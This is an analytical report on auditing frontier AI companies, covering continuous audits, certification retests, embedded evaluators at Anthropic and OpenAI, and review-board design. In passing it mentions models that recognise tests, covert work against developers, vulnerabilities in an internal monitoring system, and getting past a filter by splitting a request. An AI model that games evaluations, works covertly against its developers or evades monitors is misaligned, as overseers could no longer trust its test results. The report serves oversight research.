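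The complaints come from accountants who compete with the high-volume firms, and the vendors reply that their tools make the reports cheaper and more accessible. Both sides may be right. Collecting evidence automatically is useful if the auditor decides what to collect and tests whether it is complete. A later article in the Journal of Accountancy warns that any arrangement that limits auditors' ability to set the scope and timing or obtain evidence can threaten their independence.

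### Matching the rhythm to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose examining each part of a company about as often as it changes.

| What the auditor examines | Rhythm | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | A deep review every six or twelve months | Interview the security staff; read board minutes and incident reports |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | A review whenever one occurs | Test the new model with and without its filter; check who approved the release |
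| Live behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Continuous automated checks | Send test requests every week; compare the filter's settings with the audited ones |

This seems better than auditing everything on the same schedule. An auditor who interviewed the directors every week would learn little after the first month, and one who checked the filter's settings once a year would miss most of the changes. But speed of change shouldn't be the only consideration. Brundage and colleagues add the effect on risk, the uncertainty and the level of assurance the audit aims for. The rules on who can copy the weights may change only once a year, but one bad change could let someone steal the model, so the auditor should check the access logs much more often than the table implies.

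The proposal also needs someone to combine the findings, a job Brundage and colleagues give to a lead auditor. Otherwise, if one firm reviews governance and another runs the automated checks, neither may notice that the filter's settings changed the day after a safety manager resigned.

#### Conclusions that expire

Under the same proposal, a conclusion would lapse when its assumptions fail. The auditor would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and state which changes require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until someone has checked it. A simpler version gives every conclusion an expiry date.

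For the example chatbot, the audit's conclusion might apply to one version of the model, with the filter at its audited setting, for up to 26 weeks. If the company relaxed the filter in week 9, the conclusion would lapse then. An expiry date is still useful because some failures, such as those caused by a new method of attack, can occur even when the company has changed nothing.

Some other industries already require organisations to keep meeting a standard after they are approved. Organisations with an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company must apply to amend its approval if it changes in ways that mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies may change their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new review. Financial auditors,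 by contrast, can use materiality thresholds, which define how large an error has to be before it matters.

The threshold is important because most changes are harmless. If only 2 per cent of weekly changes invalidate the finding, a conclusion that lapsed after every change would lapse unnecessarily 49 times out of 50, and readers would soon ignore the warnings. But if only a new model counted as a material change, the conclusion would still stand after the filter was relaxed. A reasonable compromise is to run a short automated test after every change and start a full review only if the result gets worse or the change affects a listed condition.

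Brundage and colleagues also want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance. That would help auditors plan, but a company about to release a product has a reason to understate a change. Auditors should therefore have an independent way to detect changes.

Readers also need to know when a finding lapses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor, recent conclusions and any material changes. The bank could then check in September whether the March finding was still valid.

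### What an automated check does

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step design for continuous auditing that grew out of two projects. In one, a federal agency used AI to extract information from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know how the system's average confidence in each kind of information changed over time. In the other, small companies pooled health data for research, and the auditors needed to know whether the software had checked patients' consent before collecting their data.

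The auditor first chooses the questions, starting from a description of the system and the aim of the audit, and drawing on past incidents and lists of known risks. At the example company, the auditor might ask whether customers are still getting the audited model, whether the filter is working, and who has copied the weights.

The auditor then works out which records would answer each question and where they are. This is hard because different parts of a system keep records in different formats. For example, the health project's consent results and analysis scripts came from separate programs, and the auditors had to combine them before they could trace a study from start to finish.

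In the third step, software collects the records while the system runs. Waltersdorfer and colleagues warn against collecting everything, because a mass of irrelevant records can hide the important ones and expose private data.

Finally, the auditor analyses the records, reports the results and begins again. Staff without technical training can use ready-made queries, while specialists can write their own. At the example company, the checks might look like this:

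| Collect | Compare with | Report if |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to 3,000 new test requests a week | The claimed limit of 1 in 1,000 | Compliance exceeds a threshold set in advance |
| Fingerprints of the weights and the filter's settings, taken from the servers that customers use | The audited versions | Anything differs |
| The log of every copy made of the weights | The list of employees allowed to make one | An unlisted person makes a copy, or part of the log is missing |
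| The computing bills | The list of internal systems | The company is paying for a server that is not on the list |

The design is a sensible outline, but its prototype implements only part of it, and as of 2024 its makers had not yet done the full evaluation they planned. Neither project involved a frontier model or a company trying to hide something. A company that controls its own logs can edit them before the auditor's software reads them. The weekly test requests are less vulnerable to such tampering because the auditor can send them through ordinary accounts.

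#### Setting the threshold

Vadlamani and colleagues treat continuous auditing as a statistical problem. Auditors never directly observe whether a system breaks a rule, so they can only estimate the risk of a violation and intervene when that risk gets too high.

Repeating a test every week makes false alarms more likely. If an alarm goes off when a model complies with at least seven of 3,000 requests, a model exactly at the claimed limit has about a 3 per cent chance of triggering it in any one week and about an 83 per cent chance of triggering it at least once in 52 weeks. Raising the threshold to ten reduces the 52-week chance to below 6 per cent.

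The higher threshold still catches large failures. If the company relaxes the filter and the compliance rate jumps to 1 in 200, the alarm has a 93 per cent chance of going off in the first week. But if the rate rises only to 1 in 500, twice the limit, that chance is about 8 per cent. The auditor can catch these smaller failures by pooling several weeks of results, but will learn about them later.

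Better statistics cannot settle what the rule should be. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups, which is a different test of fairness. Checking the tool every hour would not have resolved this disagreement. Rules about safety are usually vaguer than rules about fairness, so an auditor should agree the criteria before automating any checks.

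Some facts also take time to discover. The auditor's software can count a chatbot's refusals immediately, but months may pass before anyone learns that a customer used an innocent-looking reply in an attack.

### The case against continuous audits

Continuous access is one reason the most thorough audits would be so expensive, but the automated tests can be cheap. Sending 3,000 requests a week comes to 156,000 a year, which is trivial for a chatbot that handles millions every day. Most of the money would probably go towards building secure connections to the company's systems and paying people to investigate alarms. Automation could lower the price over time, though Brundage and colleagues think auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow. It would make sense to start with a few checks that need little investigation, such as comparing fingerprints, and keep the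 experts for releases and incidents.

Minkkinen and colleagues think continuous auditing will suit internal auditors best at first, because it needs constant access. Using internal auditors would be cheaper, but the bank would again be relying on the seller's employees.

*User privacy.* An auditor who wants to know how people use the chatbot may have to read their conversations. Software can pick out the relevant ones, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that this filtering adds errors. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations includes a request for help with a cyberattack, and the software flags 90 per cent of these but also 1 per cent of the rest. About 11 of every 12 conversations that reach the auditor would contain no such request.

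Much of the auditing doesn't require customers' conversations. The auditor can write the test requests, and settings and access logs contain little about customers. But test requests will miss some of what real users do, so the auditor may sometimes need to read a small sample of real conversations, with names removed, on the company's own servers.

Alarm fatigue occurs when people receive so many false alarms that they stop investigating alarms properly. If the auditor watches 200 signals and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every week, there will be about 104 false alarms a year. If the company has four real problems in that time and the software catches them all, fewer than 4 per cent of the alarms will be real.

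Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about ten false alarms a year. If the software still caught all four problems, more than a quarter of its alarms would be real. It might catch fewer, because stricter thresholds also miss more real problems. Watching fewer signals is probably better, since many of the 200 will have little to do with the auditor's conclusions.

If an auditor sends the same 3,000 requests every week, the company has 52 chances a year to train its model to pass them. This can happen unintentionally, because the requests may end up in the training data with other customer traffic.

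Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test requests without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive "canary" data among the tests, which could later reveal that a model had been trained on the tests. These measures will work better if the auditor also writes new requests each week. But when measures are secret, a company can't easily challenge a result because it doesn't know how the auditor obtained it.

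A continuous auditor who talks to the same engineers every week for years may start to think of them as colleagues, and the risk is greater for auditors who work inside the company. Continuous auditing also gives auditors a reason to hide problems they missed earlier. If a filter has been failing since January and the auditor notices in June, an honest report will reveal that the previous five monthly reports were wrong.

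Changing the staff periodically would help with the first problem, and having a second auditor repeat some of the checks would help with both. At AAL-3, where continuous monitoring becomes extensive, Brundage and colleagues call for several auditors, payment from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Automated checks may reduce the closeness a little, since software can compare two fingerprints without people having to meet.

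### Quarterly retesting in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme combines a yearly audit with quarterly technical retests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside testers must check at least every three months whether the agent gives harmful answers or answers beyond its intended scope.

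Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA joined AIUC in October to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai, whose firm was AIUC-1's first accredited auditor, describes the offering as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification.

AIUC-1 partly matches the frequency of its checks to the rate of change, because it retests the agent's behaviour every quarter, more often than it reviews the company's other controls. In the ageing example, a finding about behaviour would have a 77 per cent chance of still holding just before the next quarterly retest, compared with 35 per cent just before the next yearly audit. But the schedule is fixed, so if a vendor replaced the agent's model the day after a retest, almost 13 weeks could pass before the next one.

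The certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. They should also ask which agent, tools and data the retest covered, because AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent and the vendor chooses what to certify. Four retests a year are of little use to the bank if they cover a different agent from the one it is buying.

Frequent testing doesn't make the tester independent either. The vendor chooses the auditor who collects the evidence and writes the report. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits those auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies, whose dependence on fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would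 lose money if a certified agent caused a loss they had insured. This gives AIUC a reason to test carefully, but a weaker one when the policy doesn't cover the harm.

Retesting would be easier to judge if AIUC published how many retests had found a problem that the yearly audit missed, and how long the vendor took to fix it. If almost no retests have found such a problem after several years, either the agents are very stable or the retests are too easy.

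## Auditors embedded in AI companies

An auditor with a desk at the example company could learn the same day that the engineers had relaxed the filter, perhaps from a conversation at lunch. Embedded auditors work for another organisation, so the company can't fire them as it could an internal auditor. But it can usually withdraw their access, which would leave them little to audit.

Most of these arrangements at frontier AI companies are only a few months old. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

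### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

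METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides what falls within them. If security were one category, for example, Anthropic could redact a finding that its model weights were poorly protected, as well as details that would help someone steal them.

METR's two most recent sets of reviews had different terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the lightweight review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October, or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. In METR's much deeper study of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence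 it could not discuss.

Readers therefore saw all of the review that Anthropic could have blocked, but much less of the evidence behind the deeper review. As auditors get more access, a larger share of what they know is secret, so their conclusions may become more reliable without becoming easier for outsiders to check.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but says many details are still being worked out. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the partnership's work on red-teaming, safeguards and whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*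 (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had said in September it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

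| Auditor | What it examines | What it can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models | Its findings | Redactions within set categories, and the decision about what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Redaction of confidential information; which employees Apollo can speak to freely |
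| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a second study, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Its findings | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation | One report, on released models only | Redaction of non-public information; approval of Transluce's staff and of any extra access |
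| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some of its findings | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes it but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

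Transluce is unusually open about the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because examining models that the public can't test is one of the main reasons to embed an auditor. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will probably read them.

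#### Talking to employees

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI redact evidence but not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

If an engineer at the example company told an embedded auditor about the unprotected copy of the weights, these terms would let the auditor publish the finding after seeing the server's records. If those records were outside the agreed scope and the company refused to confirm the engineer's account, the auditor could report only that refusal. The rule does protect the company from rumours, since an engineer can be mistaken.

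Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such restrictions may prevent an auditor from learning about a problem. If 5 of the example company's 500 engineers know about the unprotected copy and the auditor interviews 40 engineers at random, there is a 34 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company picks the 40, it can reduce that chance to zero. But if all 500 can approach the auditor privately, and each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, there is an 83 per cent chance that the auditor will hear from at least one of them.

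Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI still deserves some credit for letting its assessors describe these limits. Transluce plans to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and readers will learn more from that than from the phrase "employee-like access".

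### What auditors gain by moving in

Many outside tests examine a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and the danger depends on the company's controls as well as the model. Models may also recognise the final tests as tests. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, and that testing the finished model could not have caught it.

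Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it began its own pilot of embedded auditing seven weeks later, but recent experience supports the argument. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

Embedded auditors also have more context. They can ask why a team ignored a warning, or notice that people don't follow the official procedure. They can raise a problem while engineers still have time to fix it, an advantage otherwise mostly limited to internal auditors.

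Early warnings are useful only if somebody acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. None of the published terms in the table lets an auditor stop a training run or delay a release.

### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government employees who work for long periods inside the banks they supervise. American regulators have stationed teams of them at the largest banks. METR's staff also work inside the company they examine, but their legal position is very different from that of bank examiners.

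An examiner of a national bank can look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose its examiners, or end the examination because it dislikes the results. A regulator backs the examiners and can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and, in serious cases, remove its executives.

METR has none of these powers. If Anthropic refused to hand over a document, METR could complain publicly or leave. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

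The AI arrangement is better than bank examination in one respect, because METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. Regulators normally keep bank examination reports secret, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners found.

#### Capture

Legal powers have not always kept examiners independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. In his 2009 report, he concluded that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were too reluctant to speak up internally.

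The New York Fed later hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed hesitant to challenge the bank, and ProPublica published parts of the recordings in 2014. Segarra said she lost her job because she refused to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

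This is evidence that capture can happen, but not of how common it is. Beim relied largely on interviews, and Segarra's account is a single disputed case. Neither shows that working inside a bank caused the deference, because officials can also become too friendly with an industry while working from their own offices.

Bank regulators have some defences that AI auditors could copy. They rotate lead examiners between large banks, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they recently supervised. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Rotation will be harder for METR, which has few people to rotate and few companies to send them to.

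### The case against embedding

Embedded auditors depend on the company's goodwill every day. After its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged making concessions to keep good working relationships. It let companies withdraw silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

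Most auditors would leave out a weak claim as ordinary caution. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because readers cannot tell which redactions a less friendly auditor would have contested.

Auditors may also become too close to the companies they audit. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR does have other protections, since it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses free access to the companies' models.

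Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but goes too far in treating it as no check at all. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold, which a captured auditor would probably have avoided. Still, we can't tell from one disagreement how many milder criticisms the staff decided not to make. As a safeguard, colleagues who have never worked at the company could read the full draft and ask why each criticism was softened or removed.

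METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a breach at METR could expose the secrets of two competitors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A leak is less likely if auditors work on the company's equipment, but the company may then be able to see which files they open. An engineer who wants to report a problem quietly might therefore prefer to meet the auditors somewhere else.

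The pool of qualified people is small too. If each of the six companies that promised to hire external auditors took an embedded team of six, they would need 36 people. METR lists 27 technical staff, not all of whom could leave their other work. Accenture can hire far more people, but Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out in October that auditors need expertise suited to the system as well as access. According to EconoTimes, she also warned that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, which will become a bigger problem as more firms join.

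### California's Assure Act

In December 2026, California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which has not yet become law. The bill would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). It would also let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

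The bill would make embedded auditors more like bank examiners. If the law required their presence, a company could no longer end an audit by sending them home, and they would have less reason to let a doubtful redaction pass. Giving the emergency power to officials also seems sensible, because a private auditor who could stop a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would face enormous pressure not to. But officials would need to hear about dangers quickly, so auditors should be able to contact them without the company's permission.

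The value of embedded auditing depends heavily on who chooses the auditors and what they can demand to see. A company that had to accept auditors but could pick them and approve every interview would give up very little control. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Covering more companies would also worsen the shortage of auditors. The state could begin with the few companies that have the most capable models and add others as more auditors are trained. It should limit how long an auditor stays at one company, since the New York Fed's examiners had legal authority and, by Beim's account, still deferred to the banks.

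## Who should sit on review boards and audit teams

An auditor may report that splitting an attack into ten harmless-looking requests gets it past the example company's filter. Someone then has to judge whether the chatbot should stay on sale, and someone has to make the engineers act on that judgement. These jobs suit different people, so three bodies can share them.

The audit team gathers evidence and reaches findings. A review board, often called an ethics board, judges particular cases, such as whether to release a model with a known weakness. A committee of the company's directors receives the audit team's findings, as it does those of internal auditors. It can compel a response because the directors can overrule or replace executives. Merging these bodies creates conflicts because, for example, an audit team that also decided which models to release would later have to audit its own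 decisions.

### What an audit team needs to know

| Knowledge | What the example audit could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | The model refused only because it recognised the test |
| Security | A server outside the official list holds a copy of the weights |
| The field of harm (here, hacking) | A reply scored as harmless contains the one step an attacker lacked |
| Law | The company deleted records that it had a legal duty to keep |
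| Audit practice | The company chose which ten systems the auditor examined, so the findings may not apply to the other 30 |
| Social science | Engineers know about the weak filter but think that reporting it would harm their careers |
| The lives of those affected | Hospitals can't install the repair that the team assumed every victim would install |

The security expert examines how the company protects its model, while the hacking expert judges what harm the model could do to everyone else. In an audit about biological weapons, a biologist would take the hacking expert's place.

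Brundage and colleagues ask for expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They also want audits to cover social risks such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. A team of engineers and security specialists would struggle to judge those risks without a psychologist or someone who has worked with vulnerable users.

One person can cover several of the seven kinds of knowledge, and a narrow audit doesn't need all seven. For example, two people could measure the chatbot's refusal rate if one understood models and the other could tell a dangerous reply from a useless one.

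### What auditors said in 2022

The most comprehensive survey of people who audit AI is *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022). The researchers contacted 189 organisations and received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. They also interviewed leading practitioners.

The auditors most often did statistical work. Of the 46 who described what they assess, 78 per cent checked accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, and 52 per cent looked at the company's working environment and engineering process. Fewer than 40 per cent examined the diversity of the team that built the system or the protection of whistleblowers.

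Nineteen of 46 auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documents showing they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may explain part of the gap. One internal audit lead at a social media company gave a harsher explanation, having seen "lots of sticky notes" at workshops but no resulting change to a model, its code or its data.

Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. This was their most common problem, and better teams would not have solved it. Of 43 auditors, 28 had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time.

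The survey is old and contains little about frontier AI. Ninety of the respondents were in the United States, and only one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America. The researchers did not ask about the auditors' backgrounds, so nobody can use the survey to check whether auditors resemble the people their audits are meant to protect.

### Should affected people join the team?

People who live with a system may notice harms that experts would not think to test for. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai‘i, cites several earlier studies in which users found problems that expert auditors had overlooked. Twitter's users, for example, noticed bias in the program that cropped their pictures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that the company then released the code and offered prizes to anyone who could demonstrate further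 harm.

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), which concerns search results, warns that a market of expert auditors may reward those who avoid challenging the status quo. A patient whose hospital closed for a week after a cyberattack does not have this incentive, because they do not depend on future audit contracts.

However, recent studies do not establish that mixed teams find more problems. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 participants from one conference looked for ways AI systems could harm queer people. The researchers did not compare the results with an ordinary technical audit, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. The participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, so the study does not show how well community members without that background would do.

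*WeAudit* (2025) gave 45 users a tool for auditing generative AI, then asked ten industry practitioners to review the users' reports. This is a sensible way to test whether the tool is usable and whether professionals value the reports, but it doesn't show whether users find more faults than experts do. Researchers should test that by giving the same system to an expert team and a mixed team of equal size and budget, then comparing the confirmed faults each finds.

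The evidence is thin, and there are also practical objections. One person cannot speak for every hospital patient, and a company may invite a single campaigner mainly so it can say it consulted the public. Some audit evidence is also too sensitive to share widely, and an expert in hospital computing, for example, doesn't need to see where a model's weights are stored.

It seems best to involve affected people where their knowledge changes the audit, mostly at the beginning, when they can help choose what to test, and at the end, when they can help judge how serious a result is. The team should pay them as it pays its other experts. They will probably add little to an audit of weight security, because a theft could affect almost anyone and the evidence is mainly technical.

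### One firm or several?

Few organisations have all the knowledge in the table. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor could hire subcontractors, or that several organisations could form a consortium.

A single firm can connect findings more easily than separate subcontractors can. Suppose a security specialist finds an old test copy of the model on a poorly guarded server and reports it as a minor problem. A machine learning specialist would know that the old copy was never trained to refuse dangerous requests, which makes its theft much more serious. Colleagues at the same firm might discuss the server informally, but if the two work for separate subcontractors, the machine learning specialist may never hear about it.

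But a firm that does everything itself may do some of it badly. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. If that continues, large accountancy firms may lead many audits and hire subcontractors for the technical work. Such a firm can check that a subcontractor kept good records of its tests, but may not be able to judge whether the tests were good. The subcontractor also depends on the lead auditor for future work, much as the lead auditor depends on the company being audited.

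An audit of a whole frontier company is probably better run by a lead auditor with named specialists. The lead should take responsibility for the overall conclusion and employ someone able to repeat a sample of the technical work. Each specialist should sign their own findings and be free to publish a disagreement with the lead. They should all meet before the lead writes the conclusion, so that someone can raise questions the separate reviews may have missed, such as what was on an old server.

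### Why independent judgement matters

A review board needs a different kind of variety. Suppose five members vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five board members are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the board is no more accurate than one member.

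| How the members make mistakes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All five independently | 84% |
| Two always agree; the other three are independent | 78% |
| Three always agree; the other two are independent | 70% |
| All five always agree | 70% |

If three members think alike, they win every vote, which removes the whole benefit. Three people who trained at the same laboratory may share a belief about which dangers are realistic, even if they are not friends and take orders from no one.

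Board members need to be competent as well as varied. If each of five members were right only 40 per cent of the time and judged independently, their majority decision would be right 32 per cent of the time, less often than a single member. Members also need more than one source of information. If the company's briefing misleads everybody in one case out of five, a board that relies on it can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, however many members it has.

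### Five choices in designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides board design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision rules and resources.

A board could advise the directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases is attractive because the company can still stop them. Reviewing risk management takes more time and specialist knowledge than most part-time members have, and adds less if the company already has internal auditors. Other teams may also become less careful if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

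A review board can be part of the company or a separate legal entity that has a contract with it. Board members who are employees can find information more easily, but they may fear for their careers, and management can dissolve an internal board. Internal boards can still have influence, and Schuett and colleagues report that an internal committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An external board can be more independent and can hold the company to the contract, but it will take longer to learn how the company works.

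The board's survival can depend on who its first members are, so Schuett and colleagues often favour having a special committee appoint them. After that, the board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. Schuett and colleagues also think that removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that no member should be removed because the company disliked a decision. Most of the boards they looked at had 10 to 20 members.

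Decision rules change results. In the earlier example with five independent members, the company might have to hold back a model if enough of them voted against it.

| Votes needed to stop a release | Unsafe releases stopped | Safe releases stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 84% | 16% |
| Four of five | 53% | 3% |
| All five | 17% | 0.2% |

A company that wants a weak board could give it a veto but require a unanimous vote to use it. The company could also let the board meet only when invited, which would leave it unable to respond to an emergency.

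A board needs funding that the company cannot withdraw after an unwelcome decision, and information that management has not selected. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can mislead a board by burying important facts in long documents. They suggest that members build relationships with trusted employees and compare several sources.

### Three boards in practice

| | Google's advisory council, 2019 | Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | Meta's Oversight Board |
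|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise on hard questions about AI | Advise on police technology | Decide disputes over posts; recommend changes to policy |
| Legal form | Outside advisers | Outside advisers | A separate company, funded through a trust |
| Members | Eight, announced by Google | 12 at the final vote; Axon appointed the first members | 22 in 2023; a formation committee chose the first members |
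| Decisions | Advisory | Advisory, with votes | Binding on individual posts; advisory on policy |
| Resources | Four meetings planned | Two official meetings a year; $5,000 a year and $5,000 per meeting for each member | At least $30 million a year under a 2024 commitment |

#### Google

Google announced its council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Time reported that within a week one member had declined to serve and Google's staff had petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had met.

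Bryson (2019), a member of Google's ATEAC, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council was going to spend its first day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. She says Google wanted people who knew things it did not, would speak bluntly, and would change their minds when they learned something new.

These are good criteria for choosing individuals, but a board also needs the trust of the people it advises and protects. Google said it wanted a broad range of members on its council, but its staff would not accept one member who widened the political range. That is a problem for anyone who recommends diversity without saying what kind. Even if the council had survived, four meetings a year would have left little time to examine evidence.

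#### Axon

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. Its ethics board had some success for several years. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members say they influenced Axon's decisions to keep face recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

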